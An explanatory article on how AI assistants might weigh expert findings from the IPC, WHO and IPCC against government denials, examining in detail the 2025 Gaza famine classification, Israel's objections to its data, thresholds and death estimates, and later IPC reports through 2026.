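# How AI assistants should weigh expert classification bodies against official political denial

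## What does a government deny when it rejects an expert body's finding?

A classification body is an organisation that applies published criteria to evidence and issues a graded finding, such as a famine phase or a level of confidence. Aid agencies and governments rely on these findings to decide where to send food or how to respond to an epidemic. An official denial is a government's public rejection of such a finding, with or without evidence of its own. People used to learn about these disputes mainly from the news, but now they also ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about them.

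A user might ask an AI assistant, "Is there a famine in Gaza?" On 22 August 2025, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a UN-backed partnership that grades hunger from Phase 1 to Phase 5, found "reasonable evidence" that parts of the Gaza Strip had reached Phase 5 (famine). Israel's Foreign Ministry replied the same day, "There is no famine in Gaza." Axios' *Famine in Gaza confirmed by hunger monitor for first time* (2025) reported both statements.

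In December 2026, the IPC and Israel would both say that Gaza is not in famine. The IPC's *Gaza Strip* (2026), published in July with projections to the end of the year, puts all five governorates in Phase 3 (Crisis). AP reported the change under the headline *Famine has ended in Gaza* (2026). Israel rejected the July report too, and the two still disagree about whether there was a famine in the summer of 2025 and how bad conditions have been since.

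### The bodies and their findings

The IPC began in Somalia in 2004 and now works in more than 30 countries. Its analysts come from many agencies and must reach a technical consensus. When an analysis points to famine, a panel of independent experts, the Famine Review Committee, checks it before the IPC releases the result. In the fact sheet describing this process, the IPC (2024) says that it "classifies" famine and leaves it to governments and international agencies to "declare" one.

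The World Health Organization (WHO) is the UN's health agency and is governed by its member states. Its findings range from definitions of diseases to formal declarations of international health emergencies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate research for governments but does no research of its own. Its scientists attach graded terms to their conclusions. For example, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent.

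A classification has three layers: measurements, a threshold that sorts them, and a label for the result. WHO's definition of adult obesity is a simple example. A nurse measures height and weight and calculates the body mass index, the threshold is 30, and the label is "obesity".

In Gaza, health workers measure the upper arms of children aged six months to five years with a tape to find the share whose arms are thin enough to count as acutely malnourished. The IPC's threshold for this share is 15 percent (30 percent where surveyors compare children's weight with their height). Above the threshold, the IPC can label malnutrition "Extremely Critical", and if the evidence on food and deaths points the same way, it labels the whole area "Famine".

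The last step relies on judgment as well as measurements. The IPC Famine Review Committee explained in *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025) that an arm-measurement rate above 15 percent is not enough to distinguish Phase 4 from Phase 5. Analysts must also consider disease, water, food supplies and any other evidence they have. The IPC's first team classified Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City, as "at least" Phase 4 because it could not reach a conclusion about deaths. The Committee then reviewed the case and classified it as famine "with reasonable evidence". The IPC uses that grade when clear evidence shows that two of its three thresholds (for food, malnutrition and deaths) have been crossed and analysts judge that the third probably has been too.

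A label also applies to a particular place and time. The August 2025 finding of a current famine covered Gaza Governorate, about a fifth of the Strip, between 1 July and 15 August. The Committee thought conditions in North Gaza were similar or worse but declined to classify it, for lack of evidence. Khan Younis, further south, was in Phase 4, with famine projected for the following weeks. Someone could therefore have said "there is no famine in Khan Younis" in mid-August and agreed with the IPC. The Israeli denial, however, contradicted the finding. COGAT, the Israeli defence ministry body that oversees civil affairs in the Palestinian territories, rejected the claim of famine in the Strip "and particularly in Gaza City", according to L'Orient Today's *Israel rejects IPC report, says 'no famine in Gaza'* (2025).

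Large figures are easy to misread. In its July 2026 report, the IPC expected 67 percent of Gaza's people to be in Phase 3 or worse by the end of the year. Elia (2026), in *La ONU alerta*, told Spanish readers that this figure is not a declaration of famine. Phase 5 itself means "Catastrophe" for a household and "Famine" for an area, and a household can be in Catastrophe when its area does not meet the threshold for Famine.

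### Five things a denial can attack

"Israel rejects the report" could mean several things, and the Israeli statements of August and September 2025 between them cover the whole range.

1. The data. Ghassan Alyan of COGAT objected that the IPC relied on unpublished phone surveys and on assessments by UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, as Israel Hayom (2025) reported.
2. The method. COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), argued that many of the children measured were in hospitals or feeding programmes and could not stand for the population.
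3. The threshold. The Foreign Ministry accused the IPC of "cutting the 30% threshold to 15% for this report only", a charge the IPC rejected, according to JURIST's *Famine confirmed in Gaza, sparking renewed calls for ceasefire and humanitarian access* (2025).
4. The label. "There is no famine in Gaza" came from a government whose own longer report grants the "very real hardships" of civilians there.
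5. The attribution of blame. "Israel does not have a policy of starvation", Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said, in a statement that DW (2025) quoted.

It matters which of these objections a government is making, because each, if correct, leaves different parts of the finding intact. If the children in the sample were unrepresentative, the malnutrition rate is unknown and could be higher or lower than the IPC thought. (The Committee believed its figures were probably too low, since many of the children it had data on were receiving supplementary food.) If the measurements were sound but the threshold was too lenient, the same number of children are malnourished and only the phase changes. An objection to the label alone concedes even more, because it accepts that conditions are terrible and disputes only whether "famine" is the right word for them.

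Blame falls outside the three layers. The IPC scale grades how severe hunger is, and the grade would be the same if a drought had caused the hunger. But the people who publish findings often discuss causes too. The Committee's August report called the famine "entirely man-made", and on the same day the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, reminded Israel of its duties under international law. Netanyahu likewise addressed both severity and blame when he called the report a lie and denied a policy of starvation. An assistant that responds to a question about hunger with a quotation about intent has not answered the question, even if the quotation is accurate.

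### Bare denials, evidence and policy

Netanyahu called the August 2025 report "an outright lie". This is a bare denial because it offers nothing a reader could check. A denial can sound technical and still be bare. In July 2026 COGAT said that IPC reports rely on "flawed methodology, incomplete sources of information and systematic bias", a statement that Halabi (2026) reported at length in *'Severe conditions in Gaza'*. COGAT criticized the method and the data without identifying a flaw in either. Accusations about motive also fail to identify an error. A review panel member's strong political views are a reason to check the panel's work more carefully, but they don't show which number is wrong.

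The Israeli report *Politics Disguised as Science* goes beyond a bare denial by making claims that someone with the tables can check. For example, it states that the annex to the Committee's report covered about 7,500 children, although screeners had measured more than 15,700 in July, and that the full set gave a malnutrition rate of 12.2 percent, below the threshold. The IPC Famine Review Committee replied in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025). It stood by its finding, said it had used the 15 percent threshold in its Gaza reviews since March 2024, and explained that extracts from different dates differ slightly because agencies update the screening database almost daily. None of this makes the Israeli report or the Committee's reply right, and a bare denial may also turn out to be true. But a third party can make progress on a dispute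 about tables, whereas a government that only calls the finding "a lie" gives them nothing to check.

A government may respond to a finding with checkable evidence that bears on a different question. Along with its criticisms in July 2026, COGAT said that about 1.8 million tons of food had entered Gaza since the October 2025 ceasefire, three times what the World Food Programme deems necessary, and that food prices had fallen by 72 percent. These are claims about supplies and markets, whereas the IPC's phases describe what households manage to eat and what they do to get it. The IPC's July report also found that aid and imports had grown and that nutrition had improved a good deal, but it reported that 83 percent of households had no source of income. A large tonnage at the crossings and a Phase 3 classification can both be correct, so an assistant that treats them as rival answers has misread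 at least one of them.

A government may also disagree with a report's recommendations rather than its findings. The IPC's July report ends with recommendations that include an end to all hostilities and better access for commercial goods. A government might accept every figure in the report and still refuse to stop fighting, just as one might accept the IPCC's conclusions about warming and still build a coal plant. These are policy disagreements about security, money and what people owe one another, and measuring malnutrition can't settle them. Because findings and recommendations appear in the same document, a government that says "we reject the report" may be rejecting either one.

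### How an assistant arrives at an answer

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text. In the first stage of training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to better predict how a passage continues, and the model learns much of what the passages state. It does not keep a graded list of sources. If its training text contains thousands of articles about the IPC's finding and thousands that quote the Israeli reply, both influence what it learns. The text also ends at some date, so a model whose training text ended in the autumn of 2025 would have learned about the famine finding and the denial, but not about the Phase 3 classification of July 2026.

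The next stage is training on preferred behaviour. People, or other models working from written guidelines, compare and score sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind that scored well. This stage does much to shape an assistant's manner on contested subjects, including whether it opens with "yes" or with "this is disputed". Habits learned on one sort of question can spread to another. A model that scored well for staying neutral on abortion may also stay neutral on a malnutrition rate, though nobody intended it to.

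The remaining two influences act when someone uses the assistant. The system prompt contains standing instructions that a developer gives the assistant before the user writes. The developer might tell the assistant to avoid taking sides in politics or to prefer official sources, and the user often can't see these instructions. Two products built on the same model can therefore give different answers to the same question.

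In retrieval, an assistant searches for web pages or documents and adds text from some of the results to the model's input before the model writes its answer. This can make up for old training text, but the answer then depends heavily on which pages the search returns. Given the Axios report of August 2025, an assistant would probably write that the IPC has found famine and Israel denies it. Given AP's report of July 2026, it would say that the famine has ended. Halabi's article from the same day has a headline built around Israel's rejection, and an assistant that used only that article might present the whole matter as a quarrel over bias. All three are real news reports, but an assistant that ignores their dates can give a badly wrong answer even if it invents nothing.

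The assistant relies on other people's reports and takes no arm measurements itself, so any answer it gives reflects some way of choosing among those reports, whether or not its developer thought about the IPC.

### Two positions on what it should say

Under the both-sides position, an assistant should present the body's finding and the government's denial without judging which is right. Under the consensus position, it should give the expert finding as the answer and add that the government denies it.

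If asked whether there was a famine in Gaza in August 2025, an assistant following the both-sides position would say that the IPC found famine in Gaza Governorate with reasonable evidence and that Israel rejects this, give each side's reasons, and stop there. An assistant following the consensus position would begin with "Yes, in Gaza Governorate", give the grade of evidence, and add that Israel disputes the finding and on what grounds. The two replies might contain the same facts, but the assistant commits to an answer only in the second.

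Both positions concern findings. If the user then asks whether Israel should have agreed to a ceasefire sooner, an assistant following the consensus position has no classification to report, whatever the IPC recommended. It is harder to tell whether blame counts as a finding, because the Committee that applied the thresholds also called the famine "entirely man-made", a conclusion that did not come from the thresholds.

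## How do the IPC, WHO and IPCC reach their findings, and what say do governments have?

Governments help make many of the findings they later reject. A government official often chairs the team that produces an IPC classification, government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and WHO answers to an assembly of its member states. Each body also has stages where experts work on their own, so it helps to know which stage produced a finding before judging a denial of it.

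### From the country team to the Famine Review Committee

The IPC analyses data collected by others rather than doing its own surveys. In each country, a Technical Working Group gathers the data and organises the analysis. Under the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021), the government hosts and chairs this group "where feasible", and one of the IPC's partner organisations supplies a co-chair. The other members come from ministries, UN agencies, charities and universities.

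The partnership grew from 15 member organisations in 2021 to 19 by August 2025, according to The Irish Times' *How the IPC global hunger monitor determines famine* (2025). WHO is now a member, as a WHO press release carried by allAfrica (2026) mentions. An assistant that cites the IPC and WHO as two separate confirmations of the same famine may therefore be counting one analysis twice.

An analysis usually takes one to three months, with a workshop of about a week at its centre. Analysts first score each piece of evidence for the soundness of its method and for how recent it is. Phone interviews, for instance, get the top mark for method only if there are at least 150 of them and more than 75 percent of households own a working phone. (So when COGAT objects to phone surveys in Gaza, it is objecting to something the IPC has a rule about.)

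Analysts then weigh indicators that often disagree, a process the IPC calls convergence of evidence. The manual gives an example from Tete, Mozambique, in 2016, where 44 percent of households had a "poor" score for food consumption, which on its own indicates Phase 4 or worse. But the analysts noted that 13 percent had a poor score even in a normal year, and that someone who eats only cereal and vegetables every day gets a poor score. Fewer than 10 percent of households had turned to emergency measures to cope. The team settled on Phase 3. An area gets the most severe phase that at least 20 percent of its people have reached, so reading one indicator differently can move the classification up or down a whole phase.

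The group works by consensus, which doesn't have to be unanimous. A dissenting organisation can have its view recorded and passed to decision-makers, and a dispute over Phase 4 can go to an outside quality review. The IPC advises the group to show its results to senior officials before releasing them. Officials can then ask for changes, but the group should revisit its analysis only if the evidence supports doing so.

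Famine findings go through a further stage. According to the IPC, any of four events can start a famine review:

- the working group classifies an area as being in famine;
- its members can't agree on whether to do so;
- the IPC's secretariat, the Global Support Unit, is worried about famine conditions;
- a partner organisation asks for a review.

A government that chairs the working group therefore can't prevent a review by withholding its agreement. Specialists who took no part in the original analysis screen it first, and then the four to six independent experts of the Famine Review Committee decide whether a famine classification is plausible. FEWS NET (2024), a US-funded network that forecasts food crises, says the whole process takes two to three weeks. The government and the working group receive the conclusions. The working group may then adjust its analysis, and the IPC publishes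 the two reports together.

### The three famine thresholds

For a current classification of famine, an area has to have crossed all three of these thresholds:

- **Food:** at least 20 percent of households have an extreme lack of food.
- **Malnutrition:** at least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished by weight-for-height, or at least 15 percent by arm circumference.
- **Deaths:** at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger, or from hunger combined with disease. For children under five the figure is 4 in 10,000.

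A child is acutely malnourished under the weight-for-height method if their weight is more than two standard deviations below the median for their height, and under the arm circumference method if the measurement is below 125 millimetres. Swelling from malnutrition counts under either method. The two methods often identify different children, and the IPC puts the agreement between them at around 40 to 50 percent. No worldwide threshold exists for the arm measure, so the IPC set its own after research by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the European Commission's research centre.

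At the IPC's famine threshold of two deaths per 10,000 people a day, a city of 100,000 would have 20 deaths a day, or 1,800 in three months. In Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul*, L.H. Lumey, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, said that the IPC's death thresholds were designed for rural Africa and do not suit middle-income cities. A city with good hospitals starts from a low death rate, so the rate may have to rise much more before anyone can call the situation a famine. If Lumey is right, the IPC would tend to recognise urban famines too late, which is the opposite of most governments' criticism.

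"Solid" evidence is clear on all three thresholds, while the "reasonable" grade requires analysts to infer one of them. Under the 2021 manual, a solid classification normally needs weight-for-height data, and arm measurements can support only the weaker grade. FEWS NET's *Integrated Phase Classification* explains that both grades describe equally severe conditions. Until 2022 the IPC called the weaker grade "Famine Likely", which made the uncertainty more obvious.

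### One invented district

Suppose surveyors visit a district called Kelmar in March. They interview 1,000 households, and 240 (24 percent) report an extreme lack of food. They weigh and measure 800 young children and find 264 (33 percent) acutely malnourished. Both figures are above the thresholds.

The surveyors also ask households with 6,000 members in total about deaths in the past 90 days, and the households report 121. Shelling caused 40 of these deaths, and the IPC's rules exclude deaths from injuries, so the analysts count 81. Over 90 days, 6,000 people make 540,000 person-days, and 81 ÷ 540,000 × 10,000 gives 1.5 deaths per 10,000 people per day, which is below the threshold of 2. With the shelling deaths included, the rate would have been 2.2. The death rate for young children can sometimes make up for an overall rate just below the threshold, but in Kelmar it is 3, which is also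 too low. The analysts therefore classify Kelmar as Phase 4, with 24 percent of households in Catastrophe. If the government says in March that there is no famine in Kelmar, it is right by the IPC's criteria.

By June, fighting has closed the roads to the survey teams. Aid workers already in the district find that 28 percent of households have an extreme lack of food. Nurses measure the arms of 1,500 children and find 285 below the limit, or 19 percent. Nobody can survey deaths. Burial records from a few cemeteries suggest a death rate of 1.7, but clinic staff report that many families bury their dead without registering them, so the analysts judge that the true rate has probably passed 2. The Committee agrees. In August a full survey becomes possible again and finds 124 deaths from hunger and disease among 6,000 people over 90 days, a rate of 2.3.

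| Month | Extreme lack of food | Acute malnutrition | Deaths per 10,000 per day | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 24% | 33% (weight-for-height) | 1.5 | Phase 4 (Emergency) |
| June | 28% | 19% (arm) | No survey; probably above 2 | Famine with reasonable evidence |
| August | 26% | 34% (weight-for-height) | 2.3 | Famine with solid evidence |

A government contesting the June finding would do best to question the death figure, because it was the one figure nobody measured. To contest the August finding, it would have to find fault with a survey.

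A case similar to the March one occurred in Sudan in October 2026. The IPC's *SUDAN* (2026), an alert about Darfur and Kordofan, warned of a growing risk of famine. It reported malnutrition at the "Critical" level, one below the famine range, across much of Greater Darfur. *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks*, from the aid organisation International Rescue Committee (IRC), reported that in two camps in South Darfur, child malnutrition was above the famine threshold and child deaths had reached emergency levels.

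### Projections and risks

A current classification describes conditions now, while a projection describes what analysts think is most likely to happen over a stated period. In March, Kelmar's working group could have projected famine for June without claiming that famine had begun. It would have needed at least four pieces of evidence about how conditions were likely to change, and data no more than 12 months old when the projection ended.

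A "risk of famine" is weaker still. It describes a worst case that analysts consider realistic but don't expect, and the IPC does not count it as a classification. The World Peace Foundation's (2024) list of past reviews includes all three kinds of statement. The Committee found a risk of famine in Gaza in December 2023, projected famine for the north in March 2024, and went back to a risk of famine for the whole Strip that June. In July 2024 it classified a current famine in Darfur. The March 2024 statement about Gaza was a projection, so it is inaccurate to say that the IPC found famine there in early 2024.

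Conditional warnings can lapse without having been wrong. The IPC had warned of a risk of famine among displaced people around Baidoa, in Somalia, if El Niño brought severe floods. The floods didn't come, and in November 2026 the IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) withdrew the warning but kept the same people in Phase 4. Because conditional warnings are hard to prove wrong, they make the IPC's accuracy hard to assess.

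### How the IPCC grades and approves a conclusion

The IPCC takes years to produce a report. Governments first agree on an outline. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists whom governments elect, chooses among the nominees. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors, who cited more than 14,000 publications.

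Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments comment on the second. Governments then comment on the final draft of the summary. The authors must consider every comment (the 2021 report drew about 78,000), and the IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' replies.

Authors grade their conclusions on two scales. The confidence scale runs from "very low" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "very high", and it has no percentages. Authors arrive at a level by asking how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. The likelihood scale does have percentages:

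| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

The two scales can appear in one sentence. The 2021 report gives a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C, with high confidence, for how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. "Likely" means at least a 66 percent chance that the true figure is inside the range, and "high confidence" means that the IPCC considers the evidence behind the estimate good. The same report calls human-caused warming "unequivocal", with no grade attached, so the range does not express doubt about whether people are warming the planet.

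In the last step, delegates from the IPCC's member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, usually over a week or more. They decide by consensus, so a few determined delegations can hold up a sentence for hours. The scientists are in the room and can refuse any wording that their chapters don't support. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole and do not rewrite them.

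Under these rules, governments can remove a finding much more easily than they can invent one. In Berlin in 2014, delegates approving the summary on cutting emissions took out figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, which some governments feared would be used against them in climate negotiations. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, publicly objected to how much the delegates had cut on that subject. The material cut from the summary stayed in the underlying report, which is public.

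### WHO's experts and WHO's members

WHO is harder to describe as a single source, because "WHO says" can refer to a vote by governments, a decision by its Director-General or the opinion of a panel of scientists.

Governments run the WHO through the World Health Assembly, where their delegates meet each year to set policy, approve the budget and appoint the Director-General. Some findings need the Assembly's vote. Specialists drafted the current edition of the International Classification of Diseases, for example, but it became official because the Assembly adopted it in 2019.

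WHO picks the members of its expert panels for their knowledge, asks them to declare their interests, and expects them to speak for themselves and not for their governments. A panel that writes a guideline grades the certainty of the evidence from "very low" to "high", and member states do not approve the text line by line.

A committee of experts advises the WHO on international health emergencies, but the Director-General decides whether to declare one. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox, although nine members of the committee opposed it and six were in favour. A government that disputed the declaration would have agreed with most of the committee.

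Governments can also weaken a report without editing it, by limiting access to evidence. WHO can't send investigators into a country without that country's consent. A joint team of 17 Chinese and 17 international experts produced WHO's 2021 report on the origins of COVID-19. When it was published, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said the international members had had trouble getting raw data.

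### Glyphosate: can it cause cancer, and is it likely to?

WHO's cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), assesses hazard, meaning whether something can cause cancer at all. Risk, by contrast, is the chance of harm at the amounts people encounter. Bleach is a hazard in any house, but the risk is far higher when a toddler can reach it.

IARC sorts substances by how strong the evidence of hazard is. Group 1 holds those that cause cancer in people, Group 2A those that "probably" do, Group 2B those that "possibly" do, and Group 3 those it cannot classify. The groups don't rank how dangerous things are. Processed meat and tobacco smoking are both in Group 1, though smoking causes far more cancer.

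In March 2015, 17 experts convened by IARC put glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, in Group 2A. They found "limited" evidence of cancer in people (mainly non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system), "sufficient" evidence in laboratory animals, and strong evidence that the chemical can damage DNA. In 2016 a joint panel of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization concluded that glyphosate in food was unlikely to pose a cancer risk. Both conclusions came from the WHO system, and both could be correct, since the joint panel considered only what people eat.

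The EU's acceptable daily intake of glyphosate is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 30 milligrams for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. If a loaf contained 1 milligram per kilogram (an invented figure), that person would have to eat 30 kilograms of bread a day to reach the limit. The calculation doesn't apply to a farm worker who sprays the chemical every week, because their exposure is different.

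The difference between hazard and risk explains only part of the dispute. The European Food Safety Authority concluded in November 2015 that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard, and in 2017 the European Chemicals Agency, which also judges hazard, found that the evidence did not justify classifying it as a carcinogen. Both agencies were answering nearly the same question as IARC, but they reached a different answer partly because they used different evidence. IARC relies on publicly available studies, while the European regulators also had unpublished studies submitted by manufacturers. IARC considered the weedkillers that farmers spray as well as pure glyphosate, whereas the European assessment concentrated on the pure chemical. The two sides also interpreted some of the mouse tumours differently.

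People can criticise any of these choices. Outsiders can't easily check unpublished company studies, and a review that leaves them out may miss good data. But the regulators examined the evidence and gave reasons, unlike a government that simply denies a finding. If a user asks an assistant whether glyphosate causes cancer, "IARC says probably" is accurate, but it will mislead someone who wanted to know whether their breakfast is safe.

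### What a government's seat at the table does to a finding

Governments can soften findings, as they did in Berlin. The risk is greatest where officials help weigh the evidence, as they do in an IPC working group, because outsiders may never learn what the group would have concluded without them. IPCC delegates work on a summary of chapters that scientists have already written, so readers can compare the summary with the chapters.

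The Famine Review Committee gives the IPC some protection. According to an independent review by ODI, a British think tank, South Sudan's working group could not agree on six counties in 2020, and the process broke down. The working group's classification for Pibor County was Phase 4. The IPC Famine Review Committee (2020) considered additional evidence and classified the western part of the county separately as "Famine Likely", one phase higher. It left the eastern part unclassified for lack of evidence. The government asked for a review of what had gone wrong, and the US, the UK and the EU commissioned the one from ODI. Sudan's government, by contrast, suspended its participation in the IPC in December 2024.

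Governments sometimes push for more severe findings, as well as for milder ones. A government that hopes for food aid has a reason to want a higher IPC phase, and low-lying island states tend to press for stronger language at IPCC meetings. When delegations with opposed interests all have to agree, they usually settle on cautious wording. A sentence about warming that both Saudi Arabia and the Marshall Islands have accepted is therefore more likely to understate the science than to exaggerate it.

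Taking part also makes it harder for a government to deny the result credibly later. It has seen the evidence and had its chance to object, so if it agreed then and objects now, people can reasonably ask what has changed. There may be a good answer, such as new data, but often there isn't. In October 2018 governments approved the IPCC's summary on 1.5°C of warming after a session in which they could challenge the findings line by line, although the US put on record that it did not endorse them. Two months later, at climate talks in Katowice, Poland, the US, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the same report and wanted only to "note" it.

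A change of government makes this less clear, since new ministers may never have agreed with what their predecessors' delegates accepted. They still inherit the record of the meeting and can identify the line they think is wrong. A government that took no part in the process has no earlier agreement to explain, so its denial depends on the evidence it can offer.

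## What was disputed in the famine findings for Gaza and Sudan?

Israel answered the August 2025 famine finding for Gaza with about 60 pages of tables and objections. Some of the objections are good, some are wrong, and several concern numbers that nobody collected. Sudan's government responded to the findings about its country mainly by leaving the IPC.

### Gaza from March 2024 to July 2026

In March 2024, the IPC's Famine Review Committee warned that famine was "imminent" in northern Gaza. The IPC expected almost 1.1 million people, about half of Gaza's population, to be in Phase 5 by mid-July. COGAT replied with its own figures on food, water and medical supplies and called the warning an "inaccurate image of famine", according to The Media Line's *Israeli Government Body Challenges UN Report on Gaza Famine Risks*.

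In June, the IPC (2024) concluded that the evidence did not show a famine. More food had entered the north than the Committee had assumed in March, and agencies had expanded their nutrition, water and health services. The risk of famine remained high. COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later argued that the IPC could not take credit for many of the improvements, such as the opening of another crossing into the north, because Israel had made them before the IPC issued its warning. *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine* (Welsh, Alterman and Virzi, 2025) dates the surge in aid to between May and August 2024, after the warning, although the order of events doesn't show what caused the surge.

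The IPC's *Famine Review Committee* (2025) reported that a ceasefire in January 2025 brought in large amounts of food, but that none entered between 2 March and 19 May. On 22 August the IPC published its finding of famine in Gaza Governorate. Reuters (2025) wrote that 514,000 people were experiencing famine and that the number would reach 641,000 by the end of September. Both figures count people in Phase 5 across the Strip, so they include people in areas that the IPC had not classified as in famine.

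Five days later Eden Bar Tal, director general of Israel's Foreign Ministry, demanded that the IPC retract the report. He threatened to give the IPC's donors "evidence" of misconduct if it refused, according to AFP's *Israel demands UN-backed monitor retract Gaza famine report* (2025). The IPC defended its finding in a reply on 30 August, and Israel published *Politics Disguised as Science* on 11 September.

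Another ceasefire began in October. On 19 December 2025, the IPC classified the whole Strip as Phase 4, with no area in famine. The IPC Famine Review Committee repeated the same day that there had been a famine in Gaza Governorate from July to mid-August. Israel National News, reporting COGAT's rebuttal, wrote that the IPC now formally acknowledged "that there is no famine in Gaza". That was true of December, but the IPC had not withdrawn its finding about August.

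In July 2026 the IPC reported that about 1.2 million people, or 59 percent of those it assessed, had been in Phase 3 or worse between April and June. COGAT rejected the report "outright". According to Halabi, it complained that the IPC had not contacted Israeli officials before publication and had ignored Israel's data.

### The 15 percent threshold

Israel's Foreign Ministry was wrong to claim in August that the IPC had halved its malnutrition threshold just for the Gaza report, because the IPC's 2021 manual already had a separate threshold for each way of measuring malnutrition.

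The better objection, which Israel made in September, is that a malnutrition rate of 15 percent by arm circumference may not be equivalent to 30 percent by weight-for-height in Gaza. To compare the two measures, the Committee used nine Middle Eastern surveys from a 2019 paper by Eva Leidman and colleagues. The median rate in these surveys was 2.28 percent by weight-for-height and 1.23 percent by arm circumference, a ratio of about 1.9. Dividing 30 by 1.9 gives roughly 16, which is close to the standard 15 percent threshold.

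COGAT and the Foreign Ministry used the same paper but compared the two rates within each country. The ratios were 1.33 for Yemen, 1.28 for Jordan and 0.68 for Iraq. They used 1.3 for Gaza, which gave a threshold of about 23 percent. They also cited an earlier survey of Palestinian children in which the two methods gave nearly the same rate (4.0 percent by arm measurement and 3.8 percent by weight-for-height).

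Neither calculation is very secure. Nine surveys aren't many, and in a typical one only about 2 percent of children were malnourished. The ratio might be quite different in a population where the rate is many times higher. This problem applies equally to Israel's 1.3 and the Committee's 1.9.

Israel's worldwide comparison is harder to dismiss. Of the 882 surveys in the 2019 paper, 95 found acute malnutrition above 15 percent by arm circumference and only 15 found it above 30 percent by weight-for-height, so the arm threshold is much easier to cross. Israel also pointed out that when the Committee relied on arm measurements alone to find famine in South Sudan in 2020 and Sudan in 2024, the rates exceeded 20 percent.

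The IPC Famine Review Committee replied that four of its five Gaza reviews had used the same 15 percent threshold without classifying malnutrition as Phase 5. This answers the charge that it made up a rule for one report, but it doesn't show that 15 percent is the right threshold. That question is still open, and will probably stay open for August 2025, because no survey in Gaza measured the same children both ways.

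The choice of threshold may matter less than it seems. The Committee estimated that malnutrition in Gaza Governorate was doubling about every four weeks. If that estimate was right, using Israel's stricter threshold of 23 percent instead of 15 percent would have delayed the finding by about two and a half weeks. But Israel also disputes the trend.

### Children measured at clinics

Aid workers measured many of the children at clinics, hospitals and feeding programmes. Israel argued that these children could not represent the population because parents are more likely to bring a thin child to a clinic. It also cited IPC guidance from June 2025 that rules out health facilities as sites for monitoring malnutrition. In its 30 August reply, the IPC called the screenings "community-based" and said families gathered around hospitals for relative safety.

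The Committee agreed that parents of malnourished children might be more likely to attend screenings, but it thought biases in the other direction were stronger. Screeners usually leave out children who are already receiving treatment, so they count new cases and miss many existing ones. The Committee concluded that its figures were too low, both for this reason and because many of the measured children were getting extra food. That is plausible, but checking it would have required measuring a random sample of children at the time.

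Israel also made a more specific objection about dates, citing a malnutrition rate of 12.2 percent for July as a whole, while the Committee relied on a rate above 15 percent by the end of the month. Both figures could be correct. If malnutrition doubled at a steady rate during July, an average of 12.2 percent would mean it rose from about 8.5 percent to 17 percent. If it stayed flat, it never reached 15 percent. So it matters a great deal when screeners measured each child.

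COGAT and the Foreign Ministry found that some of the screening dates had changed. The Committee's August report gave a malnutrition rate of 12.65 percent for 1,892 children screened in the second half of July by Juzoor, a Palestinian health organisation. An aid agencies' bulletin of 8 August gave a rate of 8.29 percent for 5,450 children screened by Juzoor in the same two weeks, which implies a rate of about 6 percent among the additional 3,558 children. In the table that the IPC released on 30 August, most of these additional children were counted in the first half of July instead, which made the rise during the month look steeper. Israel also objected that the rates in this table weren't adjusted for age, although the heading said they were. The adjustment matters because children under two tend to have thinner arms and were overrepresented in the sample.

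The Committee said that the database was constantly updated and that it had asked for half-month figures, while the agencies normally publish whole months. It called the resulting differences minor. The different reporting periods could explain small changes in a percentage, but not why the recorded dates changed for so many of Juzoor's children. Israel suggested fraud without proving it, and late or corrected paperwork would also explain the changed dates. The agencies could settle the matter by publishing each child's age and the place and date of measurement, without names.

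### Inferred deaths

Evidence on deaths is the weakest part of the August finding, as the Committee partly acknowledged by grading it "reasonable". The IPC's threshold is equivalent to 100 to 200 deaths a day in a population of 500,000 to 1 million. In mid-August, Gaza's health ministry was reporting an average of six malnutrition deaths a day across the whole Strip. It had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition since early 2024, 107 of them among children.

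The Committee thought the true number was far higher, mainly because families were burying people who had died at home and never reached a hospital, and doctors were recording deaths from wounds or infections that a well-fed person would have survived. The IPC's threshold includes deaths from disease in malnourished people, whereas the ministry counted only those it officially attributed to malnutrition. But the ministry's count of six a day is consistent with the threshold only if it was missing at least nine deaths in ten.

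Israel replied that household surveys had not found anything like this:

- A phone survey in the spring of 2024 recorded 42 deaths among 5,707 people, or 0.55 per 10,000 per day, even with violent deaths included.
- A household survey covering the war up to January 2025 implied about 8,400 more non-violent deaths than normal across the Strip, almost all of them among middle-aged and elderly people.
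- Doctors Without Borders surveyed its staff and their families up to early July 2025. By Israel's calculation, the results implied roughly the same rate of non-violent deaths as before the war.

These surveys are good evidence that deaths had not reached famine levels earlier in the war. They don't cover the weeks that followed, when the Committee believed malnutrition and deaths were rising fast. Israel found no increase in the ministry's daily counts between 20 July and 15 August. The Committee described a sharp acceleration in July, but the ministry only began publishing daily figures that month, so part of the jump may have come from better reporting.

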